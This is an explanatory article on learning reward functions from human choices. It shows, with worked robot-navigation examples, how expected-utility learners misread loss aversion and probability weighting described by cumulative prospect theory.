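# Learning reward functions from the choices of risk-sensitive people

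## How a reward is learned from choices

Reward learning methods use people's choices to infer what a robot or an AI system should aim at. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine learns to act so that the score is high. A good rule is hard to write for a task like moving politely through a crowd, but most people can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. A reward learning program therefore takes a record of what people chose and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

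The search needs a theory of how people choose. Most methods assume that people weigh each possible outcome by its probability. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, object that, according to decades of behavioural economics, people give extra weight to rare disasters and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. A method that assumes the wrong theory of choice can learn the wrong reward.

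A delivery robot stuck behind a slow pedestrian in a corridor can either stay there or squeeze past, which saves four seconds but carries a 2% chance of bumping the pedestrian. When someone is asked which they would prefer the robot to do, their answer depends on both how much they mind a collision compared with a delay and how they treat a 2% chance. A single answer can't show how much each factor contributed.

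### Scoring outcomes and predicting choices

A common form of reward function is a weighted sum, θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a short list of measurable *features* of an outcome o and θ is the list of their weights. The program has to learn θ. For robots moving among people, Tung and colleagues use five features: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to swerve, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path and the number of collisions. The corridor example needs only two, seconds saved and the number of collisions. Suppose their weights are 1 and −100 (numbers invented for illustration). Passing cleanly saves 4 seconds and scores 4, a bump that leaves no time saved scores −100, and waiting scores 0.

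A reward function does not require hand-picked features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to compute the reward from what the agent observed and did. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a reward for language models that is again a weighted sum, but its features are the thousands of numbers by which the model internally represents a prompt and a response. The theory of choice takes the reward as input and stays the same in all these cases.

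That theory has to allow for inconsistency, since people shown the same pair twice sometimes change their answer. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference between their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

V is the value of an option to the person, and β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how consistently the person picks the option they value more. If a clean pass is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0, the model predicts that the person picks the pass 98% of the time at β = 1, about 88% at β = 0.5, and 60% at β = 0.1.

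*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives one justification for the formula, which is that the person perceives each option's value with random noise added and picks whichever looks larger. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. Other noise distributions give slightly different but similar models.

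The program looks for the weights θ that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. If a person picks the clean pass over waiting in 88 out of 100 comparisons, then at β = 1 the value difference that best explains this is log(88/12), or about 2, so each of the four seconds is worth about 0.5. Liu and colleagues identify the same calculation, with many features and many pairs, as a logistic regression on differences between feature lists. The pairs can identify only differences in reward, because adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. They also can't separate β from the size of the weights, because the formula contains only their product. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β takes a separate calibration reward that the researcher already knows, and many methods just set β to 1.

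In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. The researchers defined a clip's value as the sum of the predicted rewards along it. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the contractor could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is.

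### Demonstrations as choices

Sometimes nobody compares anything, and a person simply shows the robot what to do. Inferring a reward function from behaviour of this kind is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit demonstrations and comparisons into one scheme by treating a demonstration as a choice from a very large menu, namely everything the person could have done instead. The probability of choosing an option c is then

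P(c) = exp(β V(c)) / (the sum of exp(β V(c′)) over every option c′ on the menu)

This is the *Boltzmann* model, which roboticists also call the noisily rational model. With two options, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the best option. The model applies to many kinds of behavior. For example, Jeon and colleagues treat hitting a robot's off switch as a choice between the path the robot was about to take and the same path cut short, with the robot standing still from then on. The model's weakness is that nobody observes the menu of options, so the researcher may get it wrong.

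A demonstration can be modeled as a single choice of a whole path or as a series of choices between actions. The first model is harmless if actions have predictable results, but otherwise it treats chance outcomes as if the person had chosen them. In the second, the person values each action by the reward they can expect to collect after it. This is more natural where chance matters, since a driver, for example, controls the pedals but not the traffic lights. The second model also needs a rule for valuing an action whose result is uncertain.

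### Where expected utility enters

An option with an uncertain outcome is a *lottery*: a list of outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Squeezing past the pedestrian is a lottery with a 98% chance of a clean pass and a 2% chance of a bump. The Bradley-Terry formula requires a single number for it, and the standard step is to set

V(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ θ·φ(oᵢ)

This is the action's *expected utility*, with the learned reward as the utility. Tung and colleagues write the step in this form, and Jeon and colleagues use the same average inside the exponential of their general model. For the robot in the corridor, the expected utility of squeezing past is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × (−100) = 1.92, so at β = 1 the model predicts that the person favours squeezing past 87% of the time.

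The assumption starts to matter when the calculation is reversed to infer the reward from choices. If the person favours waiting in 60 comparisons out of 100, the value of squeezing past must be log(40/60), or about −0.4. If a saved second is worth 1, the collision weight is then about −216. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the 0.02 that multiplies it. A learning method that includes this step is an *expected-utility learner*, which treats the person as ranking lotteries by the expected value of the reward it is trying to find.

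The assumption that people maximise expected utility comes from normative decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Because the theory is about how people ought to choose, it may not fit the choices they actually make, which are what a reward learner has to model.

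### Risk-neutral in what?

Assuming that people maximize expected utility is weaker than assuming that they are risk-neutral, though people often equate the two. Someone is *risk-neutral* in a quantity, such as money, if they rank lotteries by the expected amount of it. *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008) gives the exact condition for expected utility, which is that preferences must be "linear in the probabilities". This means that the value of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The utility function can have any shape.

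Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. People tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. If the reward is the number of dollars, the Boltzmann model can't reproduce this preference. It always predicts that people choose the option with the higher expected reward at least half the time, and exactly half the time when β is zero. Kwon and colleagues therefore conclude that the model has to transform the probabilities and the rewards.

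Expected utility theory can explain the example. Let utility be the square root of the money. The sure $100 is then worth 10 and the gamble 0.8 × 11.4, or about 9.1, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the $100. In this textbook account of caution, risk aversion comes from diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further dollar matters less than the one before (O'Donoghue and Somerville, 2018, *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*). *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, by Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, adds that people may also hold different beliefs about the odds, which the theory allows. Somebody who thinks the robot bumps into people one time in ten will want it to wait, even if they handle probabilities in the standard way.

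Expected utility theory does rule out distorting the probabilities themselves. If both chances in the money example are cut to a quarter of their original values, the choice is between a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130. Both expected utilities shrink by the same factor (counting the utility of nothing as zero), so anyone who preferred the sure $100 must now prefer the 25% chance of $100. Someone who switches to the $130 violates the theory, and no utility function over dollars can explain both choices. Models that allow the switch, such as cumulative prospect theory, use weights that can differ from the stated probabilities.

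In reward learning, the two claims are easy to confuse because the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the reward is θ·φ(o), the expected reward is θ times the *average* features, so nothing else about the lottery matters. For the corridor, those averages are 3.92 seconds saved and 0.02 collisions. The learner therefore treats the person as risk-neutral in seconds and in number of collisions, on top of assuming expected utility. For example, saving four seconds for sure must be as good as an even chance of saving eight. A researcher can easily remove the assumption of risk neutrality by adding a feature such as the square root of the time saved or by using a neural network. The expected reward is still linear in the probabilities after any such change, because that linearity comes from the averaging and not from the reward function.

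### What choices without chance leave out

Many data sets for reward learning contain no lotteries. A video clip records something that happened, so a person who compares two clips compares two outcomes, each with probability 1. The sum over outcomes then has a single term, and an expected-utility maximiser and a person who badly overweights small chances will rank the clips identically. Rescaling the outcomes nonlinearly also leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as better outcomes still get higher values.

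Reward-learning queries normally show one certain outcome per option. Tung and colleagues observe that standard queries often show deterministic trajectories, while a real robot's action leads to a range of outcomes. Jeon and colleagues' general model averages over the outcomes of each choice, but they say they often simplify it to one outcome per choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the simpler form for comparisons. Convenience is probably much of the reason, since a clip takes a second or two to watch, whereas showing a gamble means stating odds or playing many clips. To show people that a tower of cups would collapse 80% of the time, Kwon and colleagues played five videos, and the tower collapsed in four of them.

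Choices between clips must still yield numbers that a machine can average over uncertain futures, and a ranking alone doesn't provide them. Knowing that someone prefers a clean pass to waiting, and waiting to a bump, doesn't tell us whether they would accept a 2% chance of a bump to save four seconds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that error-free comparisons of trajectories reveal only their order, which in general is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Mistakes can provide the missing information. Under the Boltzmann model, people err more often when two options are close in value, so with unlimited data the error rates reveal how far apart the options are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

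A person's errors are also a poor measure of how bad they consider a disaster. At β = 1, a person whose collision weight is −20 would pick the bump over waiting about once in 500 million comparisons, and a person whose weight is −300 would in practice never pick it. No real data set is large enough to distinguish these two people by their errors, yet by the expected-utility formula the first wants the robot to squeeze past and the second wants it to wait. Better questions would help. For instance, choices between a certain bump and a delay of several minutes would show how bad a bump is in units of delay, but not how the person treats a 2% chance of a bump.

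Viewers' ratings may reflect the robot's decision as well as the result. For example, a viewer who sees the robot brush past a pedestrian without hurting them may rate it lower for the risk it took. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes a related criticism of the standard model, in which only outcomes count.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* favours a model based on *regret*, the expected reward that a stretch of behaviour gives up compared with acting optimally, and reports that this model describes real human preferences better. The model could penalise a reckless pass even if it ended well. But it measures recklessness by expected reward, so it again treats probability linearly.

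When annotators train a language model, they compare two finished answers to the same prompt and can read both in full, so the options involve no chance. Liu and colleagues then give the objective for the next stage, which adjusts the model to achieve a high *expected* reward over prompts and responses, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. This stage averages over uncertain outcomes, but none of the annotators' choices has tested whether they would average in the same way.

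## How people weigh rare losses

Economists and psychologists have tested the averaging step directly by asking people to choose between lotteries with stated odds. Maurice Allais published the most famous test, known as the *Allais paradox*, in 1953. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) used a version with two choices. The first is between 2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. The second is between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Most people take the certain 2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second.

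No utility function can produce this pair of answers. If the utility of nothing is zero, taking the certain 2,400 means that

u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.66 u(2400), or 0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500)

Taking the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second choice means that 0.33 u(2500) > 0.34 u(2400), the opposite of what the first choice implies. The only difference between the two choices is that both options in the first include an extra 66% chance of 2,400. An expected-utility maximiser has to ignore anything the two options share.

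Professionals give the same pattern of answers. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, with payoffs that depended on movements of the Dow Jones index instead of stated odds. In the first choice, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that could pay $75,000 but might pay nothing. In the second, an outcome that had paid $25,000 under both options paid nothing, and 77% preferred the option that could pay $75,000. Just over half (53%) gave both answers.

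### Gains, losses and the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman's paper introduced *cumulative prospect theory* (CPT), a revision of their 1979 theory, to describe choices like these. (Whether such choices are mistakes is a separate question.) The value of a lottery is still a weighted sum:

V(A) = Σᵢ πᵢ v(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an outcome measured as a gain or a loss, v is the *gain-loss function*, and the *decision weight* πᵢ replaces the probability.

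The *reference point* is the outcome level that separates gains from losses. Two of the 1979 questions show why it matters. In one, people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In the other, they imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, but people tend to take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Ruggeri et al. (2020) repeated 17 of the 1979 questions with 4,098 people and found this reversal in all 19 countries studied.

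The gain-loss function has two properties. The first is diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a further dollar matters less the further the outcome already is from the reference point. The second is *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman used a power function for each side:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for losses, with λ = 2.25

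The numbers are medians over the people in their experiment. With these numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129.

The same participants also stated how much they would need to win to accept an even chance of losing a given sum. The median answers were $61 against a loss of $25, $101 against $50 and $202 against $100, so the gain had to be roughly twice the loss. With every parameter set to its median, including the weights described below, the fitted model instead requires a gain of about $274 against a loss of $100. Any single participant may not have had that combination of values.

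### From probabilities to decision weights

The *probability weighting function* w turns a stated probability into the weight a person acts on. Tversky and Kahneman's version is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses (they call the second number δ). At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Below 1, the curve has an inverted S shape, which lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for larger ones.

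With γ = 0.69, a person gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. In the formula, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which raised to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051, so the weight is 0.0417 / 1.051, or about 0.040. The same formula gives the 2% chance of a bump in the corridor example a weight of about 6%.

When there are several possible losses, transforming each probability separately can make a person seem to prefer the worse of two lotteries. Compare a 10% chance of losing $100 with ten separate 1% chances of losing $90, $91 and so on up to $99. The second lottery is better, since every possible loss in it is smaller. But its ten 1% chances get a weight of 4% each, or 40% in total, while the single 10% chance gets only 17%, so the person would seem to prefer the first. Tversky and Kahneman avoid this by ranking the outcomes and applying w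 to cumulative probabilities. The worst loss gets the weight w(p₁), where p₁ is its probability. The next worst gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), the amount it adds to the total, and so on up to the reference point. Gains work the same way, starting from the best.

Their example is a die roll in which the player receives the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. Each loss has a 1/6 probability, or about 17%. With the median parameter, losing $5 gets a weight of 23%, losing $3 gets 12% and losing $1 gets 10%. A loss gets extra weight for being the worst, even when it is no rarer than the others.

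Ranked weights also account for the Allais paradox. With γ = 0.61 for gains, w(0.99) is 0.91, so the last percentage point before certainty adds about 9 points of weight, while the step from 33% to 34% adds only half a point. Giving up certainty for a chance at 2,500 therefore loses much more weight than giving up one percentage point in the middle of the scale. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, define this kind of weighting function by the extra impact an event has when it turns impossibility into possibility, or possibility into certainty.

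Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another widely used formula from axioms about choice:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

This curve always crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 37%, and a smaller α bends it more. For ordinary probabilities the two formulas are hard to tell apart. They differ greatly for the very small ones that matter for accidents, as these weights, calculated from the formulas, show:

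| Stated probability | 1992 function, losses (0.69) | 1998 function (α = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 17% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 3.0% |
| One in a million | 0.007% | 0.40% |

At one in a million, the weights differ by a factor of more than 50. Prelec wanted his curve to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. At α = 0.65, doubling the risk from one in a million to two in a million raises its weight by only about 20%, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would count the doubled risk as twice as bad.

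### The corridor again

The delivery robot shows how the parts combine. The scores are as before: 4 for a clean pass, −100 for a bump and 0 for waiting. If waiting is the reference point, the clean pass is a gain worth 3.4 with a weight of 0.87, and the bump is a loss worth −129 with a weight of 0.062. The total is about −5.1, so the person wants the robot to wait, although the expected utility of squeezing past was +1.92. (The parameters come from gambles over dollars, so the result only illustrates the mechanics.)

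Either distortion alone would change the answer. The value of squeezing past is −2.8 with only the decision weights and −0.6 with only loss aversion.

The reference point matters just as much. Suppose the person expects a clean pass and sees anything slower as a loss. Waiting is then a loss of 4 seconds, worth −7.6, and squeezing past is worth −8.4. The gap between the options has shrunk from 5.1 to less than 1, although the outcomes, odds and parameters are the same. Tversky and Kahneman say no formal theory of framing is available, so a modeller has to choose the reference point by judgement.

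Because gains and losses have separate weighting functions, the weights in a lottery with both need not add up to 1, and here they add up to 0.93. Kwon and colleagues rescale them to add up to 1 in their robot's model of people, a small departure from Tversky and Kahneman's theory.

### How good the evidence is

The four medians come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, whom Tversky and Kahneman paid $25 each for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble and a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list narrowed down the sum that the student considered as good as the gamble. The students' answers did not affect their pay. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the overall pattern more than the parameter estimates, which depend on the formulas they chose.

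When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, 80% of the answers were risk-averse, meaning that the student would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the gamble. When the chance was 50% or more, 87% of the answers were risk-seeking. For gains, answers tended to be risk-seeking when a win was unlikely and risk-averse when it was likely. This *fourfold pattern* is hard to explain by the curvature of v alone, since the same person avoids risk when a loss is unlikely and seeks it when a loss is likely.

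There is much less data on 1% chances of a loss. The median student would pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, and $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400. With the exponent of 0.88, these answers imply weights of about 2.5% and 5.2%, while the formula gives 4%. Tversky and Kahneman endorse their curve only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Even so, AI researchers use their median parameter estimates as standard settings. For instance, *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) gives all four as "typical parameter values" for simulated people.

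Other studies support the shape of the curve without relying on those 25 students. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* reports tests that work for any form of v, so a wrongly chosen v can't be mistaken for probability weighting. They again show an S-shaped curve, with the bend at a probability of about 40%. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of published formulas to experimental data. The best combination used a power function for v, a weighting function by Prelec and a logit choice rule, the same logistic formula that reward learners use.

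The replication in 19 countries is the largest check on the original version of prospect theory. Ruggeri's team scaled the hypothetical sums to local incomes and compared answers across pairs of questions, as the 1979 paper had done. Twelve of these 13 contrasts held in the pooled data, and the Allais contrast held in every country. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

One of the weakest results in the replication by Ruggeri and his colleagues concerns rare losses. In one question, people choose between losing 5 for certain and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, and in another they choose between the same amounts as gains. The expected values are equal, so a person who overweights the rare outcome should accept the sure loss in the first question and take the 0.1% chance in the second. The pooled data showed this contrast, but only 63% of the countries showed it individually,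 and it was not significant among the 1,070 participants recruited through a paid online platform. Those participants probably resemble the contractors who label data for AI companies more than the volunteers do, which is a reason not to assume strong overweighting in such data. The replication can't measure loss aversion, because none of its 17 questions combines a possible gain with a possible loss.

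Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, give the best idea of how much probability weighting improves predictions of people's choices. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set, and paid participants according to one randomly selected gamble. They then used neural networks to learn the best utility and weighting functions from the data. Expected utility with a learned utility function predicted which gamble most people preferred in 81.4% of the pairs. Adding a learned weighting function raised this to 82.3%, and an unconstrained network reached 84.8%. The learned weighting function did overweight low probabilities, but much less than is usually found.

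The second function adds less than one percentage point on average, but that average covers thousands of varied gambles, and in most of them the theories agree about which option people will prefer. The classic studies looked for problems where the theories disagree, and Peterson and colleagues partly attribute their flatter curve to this difference. A robot that must choose between a small delay and a small risk of collision faces a problem of the classic kind, so the small average gain doesn't show that it can do without the second function.

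People treat a gamble differently depending on the gamble beside it, and this finding is more troubling for CPT. Peterson and colleagues nearly matched the unconstrained network with a model that switches between two utility functions and two weighting functions. One of the weighting functions overweights small probabilities, much as the classic studies found. The best predictors of which function the model used were the worst outcome on offer and the number of possible losses. So a person may not use the same weighting function w for every decision. CPT predicted choices better than the 1979 theory with little data, and slightly worse with a lot.

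Much less evidence comes from tasks that resemble a robot's. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated, they would get a $500 ticket if the light turned red. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. Most chose to stop even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and accelerating was the better option on average. Overweighting the 5% would explain this, but so would a strong dislike of traffic tickets.

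### How much people differ

Median parameters don't capture the large differences between people. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed the whole fourfold pattern. But eight were never risk-seeking over rare losses, while three were risk-seeking in 60% to 80% of those problems. A robot that assumed the median parameters would badly misinterpret those three students' choices.

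Some of the variation is noise. When the students valued the same gamble again on another day, the correlation between their two answers averaged only 0.55, so a few answers per person would give a very rough estimate of that person's parameters. Students' valuations of rare losses also barely predicted their valuations of likely losses (the correlation was 0.06), and Tversky and Kahneman conclude that there is no general trait of risk aversion.

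The replication found similar results on a larger scale. Prospect theory can account for 91% of the choice pairs, but expected utility accounts for about half of those equally well. The most common number of contrasts on which a participant's answers fitted only prospect theory was five out of 13. Age, gender, income and education did not consistently predict participants' choices, so a robot can't guess a user's risk attitude from a demographic profile.

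Peterson and colleagues found that their model, when adjusted to each participant, predicted new choices somewhat better than a version of prospect theory adjusted in the same way, with mean squared errors of 0.058 and 0.063. This shows that a model can be fitted to individuals, but they started from one trained on everyone's choices, and a robot with a new user may not have such a model.

### Reading the odds and watching the outcomes

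In most of these experiments, people read the odds. Outside the laboratory, they more often have to learn the odds from experience. Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn probabilities this way often choose as if they gave rare events too *little* weight. If so, the 4% weight on a 1% loss describes people who have read "1%", and people who have watched a process run may give the same loss a weight below 1%.

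Sampling alone explains part of the effect. Suppose that evaluators each watch 20 clips of a robot squeezing past pedestrians, with a 2% chance of a bump in each clip. About two thirds of them (0.98²⁰, or 67%) will see no bump, while those who see exactly one will observe a failure rate of 5%. The average observed rate across all evaluators is still 2%, but most have seen no failures, so a majority vote will reflect a failure rate of zero. Each evaluator would have to watch about 34 clips for half of them to see a bump.

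People may also underweight the rare events they do see, perhaps because recent clips are easier to remember. Psychologists disagree about how much of the gap remains when everyone has seen a representative sample. This matters for designing questions for evaluators, because a researcher can remove sampling error by choosing a representative set of clips. Kwon and colleagues did this with their five videos of the cup tower, but five clips can only show risks in steps of 20%, and a 2% risk needs at least 50 clips. At one to two seconds per clip, evaluators would need to watch for a minute or two per option.

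The driving study doesn't test learning from experience. One version left out the percentage but told participants that the light had turned red for 19 of the previous 380 cars that accelerated, which is still a written description of a 5% risk. Another version gave no odds, so participants had to rely on their own beliefs, and people also tend to dislike unknown odds in themselves.

An evaluator could therefore ask the robot to wait after reading about a 2% risk and let it pass after watching 20 clean runs, without any change in how much they mind a bump. A learning program that applies the 1992 weights to both answers would wrongly treat the risk as 6% in the second, when the evaluator may have treated it as 1% or zero. If the evaluator treated it as 1%, the program's estimate of the weight on collisions would be about a sixth of the correct value.

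## What an expected-utility learner infers from risk-sensitive choices

An expected-utility learner has no parameters for loss aversion or probability weighting, so when a person's choices show either, it can only adjust its estimate of the reward. Tung and colleagues expect it to mistake an attitude to risk for a difference in how much the person values outcomes. This mistake can be large, as a small example shows.

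### One shortcut at three levels of risk

A robot can take a safe route, which counts as 0, or a shortcut. With probability 1 − p the shortcut saves g seconds. With probability p the robot bumps into someone, which the person considers as bad as losing L seconds. The person follows CPT with the 1992 weighting functions and λ = 2.25, and the safe route is their reference point. To keep the arithmetic simple, v is otherwise linear. The person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

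w⁺(1 − p) · g = 2.25 · w⁻(p) · L

Here w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. The learner assumes that the person is balancing expected values, so it solves a different equation for the cost, L̂:

(1 − p) · g = p · L̂

Combining the two equations gives the factor by which the learner overestimates the cost:

L̂ / L = 2.25 · [w⁻(p) / p] · [(1 − p) / w⁺(1 − p)]

The 2.25 accounts for loss aversion, the first bracket for the extra weight people give the small chance of a bump, and the second for the reduced weight they give the large chance of a clean run. At p = 1%, the factor is 2.25 × 3.97 × 1.09, or about 9.7.

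| Chance of a bump | Cost at which the person is indifferent (L) | Cost the learner infers (L̂) | L̂ / L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.6 g | 999 g | 19 |
| 1% | 10.2 g | 99 g | 9.7 |
| 10% | 1.86 g | 9 g | 4.8 |

The factor grows as the risk shrinks, because the 1992 function inflates the smallest probabilities the most. The top row is also the least certain. With Prelec's function (α = 0.65 for both gains and losses), the three factors are about 68, 16 and 4.6. A person who ignores a 0.1% chance altogether would take the shortcut for any saving, and the learner would infer that bumps carry no penalty.

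### Using the cost at another level of risk

The inflated cost does not harm the robot's predictions at the risk level where it learned, because the error in the cost exactly cancels the error in its theory of choice. At other risk levels the two errors no longer cancel, so its predictions are wrong.

Suppose a bump is as bad for the person as losing 100 seconds. The learner infers a penalty of 1,937 seconds from choices at 0.1% risk, 969 seconds from choices at 1%, and 484 seconds from choices at 10%. No single penalty fits the choices at all three risk levels. The next table gives the smallest saving, in seconds, that would justify taking the shortcut under each penalty.

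| Chance of a bump | Person | Robot with cost 1,937 | Robot with cost 969 | Robot with cost 484 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 20 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 54 | 215 | 108 | 54 |

A robot that learned from a person's choices about 10% risks accepts a 0.1% risk for a quarter of the saving the person would want. If it learned from choices about 0.1% risks instead, it requires four times the saving the person would want before it accepts a 10% risk.

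Collecting answers at all three risk levels doesn't fix this. The expected-utility formula multiplies the cost by p, so changing L̂ by one unit moves the prediction at 10% risk a hundred times as far as the prediction at 0.1%. If people's answers are equally noisy at every level, the maximum-likelihood estimate will therefore be close to 484, the cost that fits the 10% questions. A robot that uses this estimate will be too willing to take rare risks, which are probably most of the risks a delivery robot faces.

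The error also matters when nothing is uncertain. The person would accept a certain delay of up to 100 seconds to avoid a certain bump, since both are losses and λ multiplies both. The robot that learned from choices at 1% risk would accept a delay of up to 969 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

### What a flexible reward can absorb

The reward in this example has a single adjustable number. A richer reward can absorb part of the distortion. Suppose that the person takes probabilities at face value and departs from expected value only through the gain-loss function. They then rank lotteries by Σᵢ pᵢ v(r(oᵢ) − r₀), where r(o) is the score of an outcome and r₀ is the reference point. A learner that can assign any number to any outcome can set

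R(o) = v(r(o) − r₀)

and predict every choice at every level of risk. Such a person simply is an expected-utility maximiser, with R as the utility. In the shortcut example the inflation factor would be 2.25 throughout, and a cost of 225 would fit all the answers.

This works only while the reference point stays the same. If the same person comes to regard the quick trip as normal, the safe route becomes a loss of g seconds and the bump becomes a loss of L + g, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels. The learner then infers a penalty of exactly 100 instead of 225, even though the person's expectations have changed and their values have not. A reward that took the expected trip as an extra input could represent both cases, but someone would have to find out what the person expected.

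A reward function can't absorb probability weighting, because it depends on the outcome and the distortion depends on the probability. Shrinking both probabilities by the same factor exposes the problem, as it did in the choice between $100 and $130:

- The person is offered a certain delay of 3.97 seconds or a 1% chance of a bump. They are indifferent, because w⁻ gives the 1% chance a weight of 3.97% and the bump is worth 100 seconds. The learner concludes that a bump is 100 times as bad as this delay.
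- Both probabilities shrink to a tenth, so the choice is between a 10% chance of the delay and a 0.1% chance of the bump. An expected-utility maximiser would still be indifferent. With the 1992 weights the delay counts for 0.68 and the bump for 0.84, so the person prefers to risk the delay.

Narrower data can hide this failure, though. A learner that can treat the value of time as nonlinear can fit the three indifference points in the first table to within 2% without any probability weighting. To do so, it has to value a gain at g^1.42 and a bump at −3.65 × L^1.42. These values imply that each further second saved is worth more than the one before, so the learner would predict that the person prefers an even chance of saving 20 seconds to a sure 10. The person actually takes the sure 10, because they give the even chance a weight of 42%, which makes it worth only 8.4 seconds. A good fit on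 one family of gambles therefore doesn't show that the theory of choice behind it is right.

Many learners can't reproduce loss aversion with any reward weights, because their reward is linear in time and counts a second lost exactly as much as a second gained. A person with λ = 2.25 accepts a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 seconds only if the possible gain is at least 22.5 seconds. The linear learner predicts that the person will accept any gain over 10 seconds, whatever weight it gives to time. Giving lost seconds their own feature would solve this problem. It would not be enough for the simulated people of Tung and colleagues, who apply v to the whole score θ·φ(o) minus a reference point, so that whether a lost second counts as a loss also depends on all the other features.

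### Rewards that add up over time

A reinforcement learner usually receives a reward at each step and maximises the sum, with later rewards discounted. People may instead judge a trip as a whole, caring whether they arrived late but not about every second at a red light. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a step-by-step reward can't reproduce the preferences of people who judge this way.

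Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns two reward functions of state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the totals of the two rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Applying an increasing function to a total preserves the order, so the result can be the total of another such reward only if the function is a straight line. Skalse and Abate state this explicitly for the standard risk-averse utility functions, including the exponential and the logarithm. The same reasoning covers the gain-loss function of CPT when a person applies it to the whole trip.

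The value of the next step depends on what has already happened. A robot 30 seconds ahead of schedule can lose five seconds and still be early, but a robot that is already late would fall further behind. A reward that depends only on the current state and action must penalize both robots equally for the delay.

Environments shaped like a tree, where only one history leads to each state, are an exception. There the state records the past, so a suitable reward can reproduce any curve. Skalse and Abate think this exception matters little in practice, because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to a different one. Their requirement on the discount factor is mild, since practitioners almost always set it above 0.5 and typically to at least 0.9. The theorem does not establish how much a robot loses by using the best straight-line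 approximation. The loss could be small for short trips with little at stake.

### Rewards learned from clips
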